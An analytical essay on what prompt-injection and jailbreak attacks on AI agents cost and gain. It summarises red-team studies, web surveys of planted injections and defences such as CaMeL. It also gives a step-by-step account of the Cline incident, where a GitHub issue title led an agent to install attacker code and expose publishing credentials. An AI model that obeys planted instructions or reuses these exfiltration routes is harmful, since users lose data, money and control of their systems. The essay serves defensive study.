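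Extra effort by the defender helps just as little. If a developer generated a thousand answers to every prompt and kept the best-behaved one, this would take a thousand times the compute, but the attacker would have to add at most a sentence or two to the attack.

A short prompt can still be hard to find, just as a 128-bit cryptographic key is hard to guess even though it is only 16 bytes long. Thirty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10¹²⁰ sequences, so a blind search for a three-sentence prompt of that length would be hopeless. Wolf and colleagues found theirs with little effort by training a copy of the model to behave badly and having it write the prompt. To use this method, an attacker without the model's weights would need a good imitation of the model.

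The theorem also fits prompt injection imperfectly. It covers prompts that the attacker writes alone or, in an extension, after a fixed set of protective instructions. An injection arrives inside someone else's task, in text that the developer may have trained the model to distrust. If that training stopped the model from treating untrusted text as evidence of how to behave, β would approach zero for such text and the required length would grow without limit. Lowering β could therefore increase the required length far more than lowering α. Ordinary safety training may raise β, since Wolf and colleagues found it about five times higher in the safety-trained Llama 2 than in the version without safety training. However, they measured the attitudes expressed by a 2023 model, not the actions of an agent.

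### When the agent cannot know

The theorem also assumes that the bad component behaves badly whatever the prompt, but few actions by an agent are wrong in every context. Suppose someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Paying is right only if the claim is true, and the email may read the same either way.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases an impossibility argument on such cases. Let p be the probability that the agent pays after reading the email. The agent then wrongly refuses a genuine approval with probability 1 − p and wrongly pays on a fake one with probability p. These two error rates add up to 1 whatever value of p training produces, so at least one of them is always 50% or more.

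In such a case the attacker only has to write a believable email, and no amount of adversarial training can make the attack harder without also blocking genuine requests. Verification can make it harder. If the agent can look up approvals in a database that outsiders cannot edit, it can tell false requests from genuine ones, so the attacker has to break into the database or deceive the head of department. An attack can therefore be made only as hard as faking the weakest evidence on which the agent will act.

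Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian limit their proof to situations where a legitimate case and an attack look identical to the agent, and they don't prove that every deployment contains such a pair of cases. They support the "always" in their title with an informal argument that attackers can invent endless new contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. That argument is persuasive for an assistant with broad duties and little supervision, but much less so for an agent that only issues refunds against a list of approvals.

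Their experiment suggests how little effort these attacks take when the agent can't check anything. The target was an email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for tasks such as summaries. Another copy of Sonnet wrote emails that made sending a reply seem authorised, most often by faking an earlier message from the user. This attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails, and its first email worked 61.4% of the time. The best emails, sent unchanged to other models, worked in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

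A better-designed assistant could have stopped many of these attacks. This one was told to act without asking the user, and it could not search the user's sent mail for the message that the attacker had made up. Many of the replies would also have been harmless confirmations. The 96.7% is evidence about agents that accept claims without checking them, and a mail program could easily check some of those claims.

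Existing defences did badly on the same kind of email. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier did about as well as chance at telling false claims of authorisation from neutral requests. Llama 70B wrongly replied to 54.0% of the emails with false claims, and the version with SecAlign training replied to 88.2%. A rule from the user worked better, at least where nobody was trying to deceive the agent. In a test with emails that mixed a permitted request with an unauthorised one, GPT-5.4 wrongly contacted an outsider in 34% of scenarios, but in none when the user had said that such messages needed approval.

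Attackers can also mislead commercial agents by planting false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that made browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click where the attacker wanted, and made coding agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI, run the attacker's code.

### How much do extra attempts buy?

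Where the agent does have enough information to resist, the attacker's cost depends on how quickly repeated tries succeed. Feng and colleagues' formula for Best-of-N, the jailbreak that randomly alters letters, is a power law. If its exponent, α, is 0.4, as in the earlier example, halving the share of unbroken requests takes almost six times as many tries. More tries keep breaking more requests, but each new success takes more tries than the last.

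Franco (2026) found in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* that persistence helped attackers even less. An attacking program tried 7,826 harmful requests on three Claude models and could refine each one in up to three steps. The first step produced 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of the 670 against Fable 5.1, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third step.

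Three steps are too few to predict how an attacker would do on the two-hundredth. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, about two-thirds of the attackers' wins came after the third round. Longer tests still show diminishing returns on some targets. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that Gray Swan's Shade attacker succeeded against the older Opus 4.5 in coding 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. If the attempts had been independent and the scenarios equally hard, the success rate with 200 attempts would have been 45%.

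A flat curve describes only one attacker, so a better one may still succeed in the remaining scenarios. Opus 4.6 resisted all of Shade's attempts in the same coding test, but by September a better-trained Shade could break newer Claude models in nearly every coding scenario. A cryptographer would call the improved Shade a shortcut, which is rare enough in cryptography to make news, but attackers on language models find new shortcuts every few months.

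A new model is not always better protected than the last. On the attacks that Franco ran against all three models, 2.72% succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. Most of the increase came from a single persuasive rewording of the request, which succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the size of the change is uncertain. These attacks were jailbreaks, whereas in Anthropic's injection tests with the newer Shade, Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5. A developer can apparently gain bits against one kind of attack while losing them against another.

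### Does more computing power favour the defender?

Even without a cryptographic gap, defenders could win if their spending raised attackers' costs faster than it raised their own. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured this for models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. Most of the models did simple classification tasks, such as detecting spam. The researchers trained each model against GCG, the gradient-based attack, and measured how much computation GCG then needed to reach a 2% success rate.

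Howe and colleagues plotted attack computation against training computation, with both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training computation doubles the computation an attack needs. They found slopes below 1 for every model size, so attackers could keep their success rate by increasing their computation more slowly than the defender. If the slope were 0.5, for example, the developer would have to quadruple its training computation to double the attacker's. In cryptography, the equivalent curve bends upwards so steeply that the slope soon stops mattering.

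Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, but more computation to reach the same level of robustness. Attacking them also took more computation, and the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more computation than defending it. Larger models also resisted better when the attacker moved the hostile text from the end of the input to a point nine-tenths of the way through, but no model resisted reliably when the text came at the beginning.

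These results are best treated as historical, and more recent figures also need care. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' comparison of a small and a larger model, each query to the larger one took about 14 times as much computation, so most of the twentyfold rise in the computation GCG needed may come from running a larger model. Someone attacking a commercial agent pays the provider's price, which needn't rise with the model's size. OpenAI's spending on GPT-Red is the closest thing to a modern test, but the published results don't show how much protection OpenAI would have gained by spending half or twice as much.

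The slope also doesn't account for how many people each side can spread its costs over. A developer trains a model once for all its users, so an extra million dollars of training costs one dollar per person across a million users. Howe and colleagues' attacker ran a new search for every input. Spreading the training cost favours the defender when the attacker wants one victim, but a mass attacker can spread the cost of a reusable injection over the same million people.

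### Can a model think its way out?

With reasoning models, defenders can also spend computation on each request instead of in training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested this on OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a particular word instead. As the model reasoned for longer, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings, although nobody had trained the model against these attacks.

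The result was less dramatic with human attackers. Forty testers tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, which is roughly a doubling, or about one bit.

Later results are mixed. The table gives attack success rates with reasoning off and on. Most of the Claude figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.8 figures come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, and the figures for Alibaba's Qwen-Flash come from *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026).

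| Model and test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, coding, one attempt | 31.6% | 18.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5, computer use, one attempt | 19.0% | 41.8% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, one attempt | 35.4% | 28.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, one attempt | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, known attacks on tool use, 100 attempts | 14.8% | 21.7% |
| Opus 4.8, browser with safeguards, share of attempts | 0% | 0.5% |
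| Qwen-Flash, banking tasks, plain-language injection | 33.3% | 66.0% |

Anthropic could not explain the increase for Opus 4.6 on tool use because it had no access to the test scenarios. It saw no such increase in its other injection tests of that model. The researchers suggest that reasoning made Qwen-Flash better at carrying out complicated planted instructions but not at recognising them.

Reasoning seems to help most when the model has a clear rule to apply. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) let the open model QwQ-32B reason for up to 16,000 tokens instead of 100, and the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. They attribute the improvement mainly to their prompt, which told the model not to follow instructions in the data. Zaremba and colleagues found little benefit when the rules were ambiguous.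 *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already robust, so reasoning may amplify the benefit of adversarial training more than it replaces that training. Reasoning also cannot tell an agent whether the head of department really approved a refund.

Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker could sometimes get o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to fool, though a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. Wu and colleagues warn that a model that calls tools while it reasons can do harm before it reaches its final answer. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found that with reasoning on, the outcome depends less on the agent's initial reading of the injection and more on the reasoning that follows. A monitor could try to intervene during that reasoning, but it would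 have trouble telling whether the agent was going to obey, because the agent discussed the injection early on in most runs where it obeyed and in nearly half of those where it resisted.

The developer pays for longer reasoning on every request, including the great majority that contain no injection. A longer encryption key also requires more computation each time, but it reliably increases the attacker's work by an enormous amount.

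### What happened with adversarial images

Researchers faced a similar contest in the 2010s, when they discovered that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Defenders had an unusually well-defined problem, since a typical test let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, but they still made slow progress. Nicholas Carlini, who also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, said in a 2024 talk that Zaremba and colleagues quote that the field had written "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

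Zaremba and colleagues cite a billion-parameter model from 2024, trained on about five billion examples, that classified 83.9% of ordinary images correctly and 71% of images under attack. The attacks, which could change each pixel by at most 4 steps, spoiled about 15% of its correct answers. The 71% was more than ten percentage points better than earlier work, but it took a huge amount of training and still left a failure rate that would be alarming in an agent with access to a bank account.

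Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models are a harder case. An attacker can write any text, so developers can't specify in advance the full set of attacks to train against, as they could with small changes to pixels. The paper also argues that people still find better attacks on language models than programs do, which leaves developers short of strong attacks for training and testing. But GPT-Red has since broken far more scenarios than human testers did. Developers now have more good attacks, and so do attackers with similar programs.

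Other differences favour the defender. Image researchers often gave the attacker the model's weights and unlimited attempts, while someone attacking a commercial agent usually doesn't have the weights and may lose their account. Rando and colleagues also mention the view that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler to stop than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour, whereas a classifier has to choose the right label every time. That argument is weaker for prompt injection, since the user often wants the agent to send an email or pay a bill. But an agent that can't tell whether a payment is legitimate can ask before paying, an option that an image classifier usually lacks.

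## What do real attacks show about attackers' costs and gains?

Almost all the evidence about agents so far comes from attacks that researchers ran or invited. Criminals could have used many of the same techniques, so we need to know how often they do and what they gain.

### What people plant on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed public count of injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They found injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Adding results from two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections.

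Hardly any of them tried to steal anything.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 |
| Forbidding the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 |
| Replacing the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

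Some injections had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine targeted only the developer's instructions to the agent. Most of the injections came from the sites' own operators, many of whom apparently wanted to keep bots away.

Khodayari and colleagues also gave pages containing 100 of the injections to 13 models and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, including 5 of the 800 runs with closed commercial models. About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then, whereas the average phishing campaign ends within a day. Apparently nobody had found these injections harmful enough to remove.

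Google reported a similar search in April 2026, covering the two to three billion pages that Common Crawl collects each month. Its staff searched for known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a few attempts at data theft, one of which was evidently a site owner's experiment. They saw no significant use of the more advanced attacks researchers published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase may be from a very small base.

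Security vendors report more alarming examples, though they also sell protection against these attacks. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, described 12 cases from its monitoring data. One page told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another told them to buy running shoes. A scam page selling "military glasses" contained 24 hidden injections aimed at AI systems that screen advertisements. The injections were meant only to get the ad past screening, and the scammer would still have had to deceive people to make money. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker. In July, the vendor Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

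Another vendor, Check Point, reports the fastest growth. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. Long prompts are more typical of indirect injection than of someone typing into a chatbot, but length alone doesn't show that a prompt was an indirect injection. The report's summary doesn't say how many prompts Check Point observed or how many of the attacks worked.

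The two web surveys probably missed the most dangerous injections. Searching for stock phrases finds crude attacks, but the attacks that worked best in laboratory tests presented the malicious action as a step in the user's task and needed no such phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out private email and most social media, and a site can hide an injection from crawlers by showing it only to the agents it targets. The surveys are good evidence that crude injections on public pages do little harm, but they provide almost no evidence about carefully written emails sent to one company's agent.

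Attackers also use injections for purposes other than theft. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a group that put an injection in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. The injection referred to nuclear weapons, presumably to make the model refuse to continue. Adding a few lines of text took the group almost no effort, and even a short delay to the analysis could be useful.

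### Job applicants and tools for rent

Some job applicants put prompt injections in their CVs, telling AI screeners to rate them as exceptional. Akdemir and Levy (2025), who work for the job site Indeed, reproduce examples from real CVs in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*. In every case they identified, the applicant had hidden the text from human recruiters by making it tiny and white. Many of the phrases circulate online as ways to "game the system".

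Copying such a phrase takes a minute, and delivering it takes no extra work because the applicant is sending the CV anyway. The main risk is getting caught, since a CV has the applicant's name on it. Suppose the injection wins an otherwise unlikely interview with probability p, and that interview is worth V. A recruiter notices the trick with probability q, and the applicant then loses D. The applicant gains on average when pV > qD. For applicants whom the employer would have rejected anyway, D is close to zero, so the weakest candidates have the most reason to try.

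Akdemir and Levy tested ten of their own injections on five OpenAI models with 24 combinations of prompts and defences. The reasoning model o4-mini resisted them all without extra protection, and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini did so with suitable safeguards. These were static attacks, but most applicants probably don't use anything more sophisticated. A hardened model can therefore defeat the usual attacks without stopping people from trying them, because they lose so little if they fail.

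Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that the security vendor Proofpoint had found sellers on underground forums advertising prompt injection tools for $150 a month. The tools hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. If each success brings in $50, as in the earlier email campaign, a customer needs three successes a month to cover the subscription.

An advertisement doesn't prove that the product works. Somebody with a reliable way to rob thousands of agents might rather use it than rent it out for $150. But criminals rent out phishing kits too, and a seller may prefer to leave the risk of arrest to the customers.

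Proofpoint says criminals have been slower to target AI systems than many security leaders expected. It speculates that they have too little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Florêncio and Herley explained unused attacks on bank cards in much the same way.

### How a bug report hijacked a coding agent

One of the best-documented real attacks began with the title of a bug report for Cline, an open-source coding agent with 5 million installations by its developers' count. On 21 December 2025 the developers added another agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, to sort the "issues" posted about Cline on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue. The software put the issue's title directly into the sorting agent's prompt, and that agent could run commands on the computer it ran on.

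The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that an attacker could write a title telling the agent to install a helper program before continuing, and that program could be the attacker's own code. The agent obeyed in every test Khan ran on a copy of the project, even though it used the model that had resisted attacks best in Gray Swan's competition. The malicious action looked like routine preparation for the agent's job, and nothing outside the model prevented it.

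Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and sent three reminders over the next five weeks, but got no substantive reply. Meanwhile, somebody else found the tests because Khan's copy of the project was public.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) uses GitHub's public records to trace the attack to an account whose name imitated an official GitHub one. On 28 January, the account copied Cline's code. Twelve minutes later, it posted an issue with a title adapted from Khan's tests. It closed the issue after about five minutes, then opened and closed others over the next few days.

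The hijacked agent had no access to the credentials for publishing Cline, so the attack needed several more steps:

1. The agent installed the attacker's program, which could then run commands on the same computer.
2. The program filled the project's cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub discarded the genuine files to make room.
3. The program put altered files in their place.
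4. The job that published Cline's nightly test version loaded the altered files, which gave the attacker access to the publishing credentials.

Khan had already released a free tool that automates the work on the cache.

Khan went public on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the developers removed the vulnerable agent and began replacing the credentials. But they deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes Cline's command-line version. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. Cline took about eight hours to replace that version. People downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in that period, according to a count by the security company StepSecurity cited in *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

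The damage was slight. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline says nobody accessed or stole user data. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws for rewards, partly because the same account had just tested a project another company had set up for such hunters. A malicious intruder could have done far more harm. Cline's main product is an extension for code editors, and Khan points out that the credentials for publishing its nightly version also worked for publishing the main version, which updates automatically for many users.

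The attacker's discovery cost was close to zero because Khan had already done the difficult part. Delivery required a free account and a few issue titles. The attacker needed to hijack only one agent to reach thousands of computers, so V has to include everything the agent's access leads to. If the altered version had stolen $10 from each of 4,000 users, the attacker would have made $40,000.

Cline removed the agent 39 days after Khan's first report, but only half an hour after publication. The npm token remained usable for another eight days. Rapid patching limits N only if someone reads the report and checks that the repair worked.

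### What bounties and prizes reveal about cost

Bug bounties give a rough idea of what an attack is worth. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes an attack on AI assistants in five browser environments, including Google's Gemini in Chrome and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. The researcher Gal Weizman earned more than $20,000 in bounties for it, about 1/250 of the $5 million or more that Crowdfense was offering for iPhone zero-days in 2024. The attack is also harder to carry out than an ordinary injection, because the victim must already have installed a malicious browser extension, which then feeds instructions to the assistant.

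A low price can mean either that an attack is easy to find or that it brings in little money, and a bounty doesn't show which. Companies set their own rewards, and researchers also work for reputation. But if Weizman expected to earn about $20,000, the work was presumably worth doing for that amount. That is too much to spend on robbing one ordinary person, but little to spend on attacking products with millions of users.

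Freysa, a game that began in November 2024, came closer to measuring the cost of an attack because players had to pay for each attempt. An AI agent controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. Players paid to send it messages, and the fee rose from about $10 to about $450 as the game went on. The 482nd message won about $47,000 by convincing the agent that its function for paying out money was for receiving it. (This was a direct injection, since the players wrote to the agent themselves.)

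Most of the pot came from the fees, so the players together spent roughly as much as the winner gained. Without the fees, sending 482 messages would have cost very little, so it was the game's rules that made the attack expensive, not the model's resistance. An email provider could in principle also charge strangers to write to an agent, but few legitimate senders would want to pay.

Most contests charge nothing to enter, so their prizes are a poor guide to the cost of an attack. Gray Swan paid less than $5 in prizes per successful attack, and many participants presumably spent more than $5 worth of time on each one, perhaps because they enjoyed the challenge or wanted recognition.

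A contest that nobody wins is even harder to interpret. Irarrázaval's challenge, in which 6,000 emails failed to extract secrets from an assistant, is good evidence that the assistant resists the kinds of attack people sent. But the size of the prize limits how much effort is financially worthwhile. If a contest offers $1,000 and an expert values their time at $100 an hour, the prize justifies at most ten hours of work even if the expert is certain to win, and only two if the chance of winning is one in five. An unclaimed $1,000 prize therefore doesn't rule out an attack that would take an expert a month to develop but could be very profitable against a million inboxes.

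Someone who already has a working injection may also choose not to enter, because the organisers would see it and could pass it on to the developer. A better test would keep raising the prize until somebody won, as happened in Freysa. The winning sum would be a rough upper limit on the cost of finding that attack.

### Too expensive, or not yet worth the trouble?

The damage so far has been modest, perhaps because attacks already cost too much or because hijacked agents don't yet provide enough worth stealing. Google sees some truth in both explanations. It says that people used to regard indirect injection as exotic and difficult, and that even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. It expects more attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

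Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle for most attackers. If it were, there should be signs of serious attackers trying and failing, but the web surveys found mostly pranks and copied phrases. The surveys would have missed many serious attempts, however. Attackers also don't need expensive tools, because researchers have published attack programs that anyone can download. The person who attacked Cline copied an injection from a public test. Cost is more likely to be the main obstacle in attacks on the best-protected products, such as Claude Cowork with its safeguards on.

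The second explanation fits Proofpoint's observation that criminals still make good money from deceiving people. It also means the situation could change quickly. In the earlier email campaign, each success was worth $50 and each email cost a tenth of a cent. Suppose that only one hijacked agent in 100 can make a payment without asking its user, and that the others are worth nothing to the attacker. The average success would then be worth 50 cents, and the campaign would make a profit only if more than 0.2% of emails succeeded. If half of all agents could make such payments, the average value would rise to $25 and the threshold would fall to 0.004%. Developers would have to make their models 50 times harder to fool to offset that change.

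The recorded losses are a minimum. Some damage may have gone unnoticed, since a hijacked agent can still complete the user's task, and companies don't always publicise attacks on their own systems.

A shortage of worthwhile targets and the continued success of phishing seem to explain today's low losses better than the cost of attack does. The attack on Cline supports this, since the agent used one of the most resistant models of its time but had access that could lead to millions of computers. The low losses are therefore weak evidence that hardened models will keep deterring attackers once more agents can spend money or publish software on their own.

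## What is needed besides a harder model?

The attack on Cline worked because an agent that sorted bug reports could also run commands. If the agent had only been able to attach labels, the same issue titles would have caused nothing worse than a mislabelled bug report, even though the model would have been just as easy to fool.

Limits of this kind lower V, the attacker's gain per success, instead of raising the cost of an attack. In the earlier email campaign, each email cost a tenth of a cent and 1% of emails succeeded. If a limit cut V from $50 to 10 cents, each email would on average earn back only its own cost, and the attacker would never recover the $1,000 spent on discovery. Limits often reduce the victim's loss too, which matters when the attacker isn't after money. For example, a spiteful ex-colleague can't make an agent send a resignation letter if the agent can only save drafts.

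### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Bargury's attack on ChatGPT used all three. The agent could search the victim's Drive, it read a document Bargury had shared, and it could load an image from his server. Without the last ability, the agent could not have sent him the keys.

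An assistant needs private data to be of much use and outside text to handle email, so Willison recommends cutting off outside communication in most cases. OpenAI now offers a setting that does this. According to its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode and deep research. This works even if the model doesn't recognise an injection. But users who want an agent have to give it up, and the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex. A planted instruction can still corrupt an answer, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that no data will leak.

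Blocking every way for data to leave is harder than it sounds. Anthropic had allowed Claude's page-fetching tool to open only certain addresses, including links on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's name, home city and employer by following one link after another. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. Claude Cowork had a similar flaw, because its list of permitted destinations included Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker could have an account to receive stolen files. Closing these routes doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, unlike a patch against one injection.

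The trifecta describes only data theft. The resignation email needed no private data, and an order to delete files or pay a false invoice doesn't need any either.

### Fewer permissions and fewer questions

The more general rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that a program should have only the access its task requires. For coding agents, Willison advises that any keys the agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) also recommends a paper in which 11 researchers propose agents that deliberately can't solve arbitrary tasks. Such limits are easy to set for an agent that sorts bug reports, but much harder for a general assistant whose owner may ask for anything.

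Many developers handle the difficult cases by having the agent ask its user before it acts. This works only if people read the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

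The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real owners would be. Even so, the result is far too low to rely on. If confirmation stopped 13.6% of the successful attacks in the email campaign, the attacker would break even after about 2,300 emails instead of 2,000.

Anthropic replaces most of these questions with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That is much better, but the classifier has the same weaknesses as other monitors. Willison doubts that it could stop a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run an innocent-sounding helper program before the tests. Neither a person nor a classifier can tell from the command alone that the helper steals data.

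Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, perhaps because a plan is rarer and more interesting than a command. They may also reject some plans simply for being bad. Agents should therefore probably ask users to confirm only a few important decisions. For a bank transfer, the bank's own software should show the recipient and the amount, because a hijacked agent could misstate them.

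### How CaMeL works

CaMeL limits an agent separately for each request. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

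1. A "privileged" model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no model inside, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which an outsider may have written.
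5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. If not, the software asks the user.

Suppose the email contains a planted order to forward the whole inbox. Only the quarantined model reads the order, and it can't forward anything. The attacker can still try to make that model return the wrong address, which is why the last two steps matter. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023 without those steps, and the DeepMind researchers pointed out that an attacker could then redirect the message.

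*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee, control-flow integrity. An agent has it if it can only follow a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information. Planted text can't add a tool call to that plan, however much the attacker spends on wording. This is a provable guarantee for one class of attacks.

### What CaMeL leaves open

Planted text can still influence which part of the plan the agent follows. Suppose the plan is to pay an invoice if it matches an order and otherwise to email the supplier. A false document can make the quarantined model report a match, and the agent then pays without leaving its plan. Researchers call this branch steering. It is a particular problem in computer use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes how a fake button on a web page can lead the agent down a dangerous path that its plan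 allows. The defence in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) asks the user for security-critical details during planning. The user therefore has to answer some of the questions CaMeL was supposed to avoid, though at a moment when they are paying attention.

The policies are another weak point, because somebody has to write them and keep them up to date. Allowing data to go to more recipients without approval means fewer questions for the user, but it makes leaks more likely. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no obvious protection when the user has pasted an attacker's text into that request.

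The guarantee can also disappear when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's inventors, gave three agents CaMeL's fixed plans but no policies. The user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent put the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though every agent had followed its own plan.

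The proposed solution is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, so that no planning model ever reads the data. On a benchmark with 949 attack cases for each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

CaMeL's greatest drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. The planning model must write its program before seeing any of the data and can't revise it afterwards. In a test on industrial maintenance and similar professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better models may make the design more practical.

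### Do lighter restrictions work?

Other researchers have tried to keep more of the agent's flexibility. In Progent, a language model writes rules for each task about which tools the agent may use, and ordinary software enforces them. In DRIFT, a model plans the agent's steps and checks later actions against the plan. ROPE traces the source of each sensitive detail of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, and blocks the action if the detail came from untrusted text.

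*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested all of these against an attacker that knew neither the defence nor the user's request. The attacker had six rounds to improve each injection and was told only how many of several different user requests the injection had hijacked. These conditions are closer than those of most tests to what someone emailing strangers would face. The table shows results on 389 AgentDojo attack cases and the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

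| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: attacks succeeding | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks succeeding | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 66.7% | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 63.2% | 1.5% | 73.7% |
| DRIFT | 6.4% | 49.1% | 1.0% | 50.9% |
| ROPE | 4.4% | 59.6% | 1.8% | 66.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 52.6% |

All four cut the success rate by a factor of about five or more. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the table shows, since six rounds is a small number. An attacker could also have used the benchmark's fixed injection, which succeeded slightly more often against Progent and ROPE on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL's few failures were all in travel tasks.

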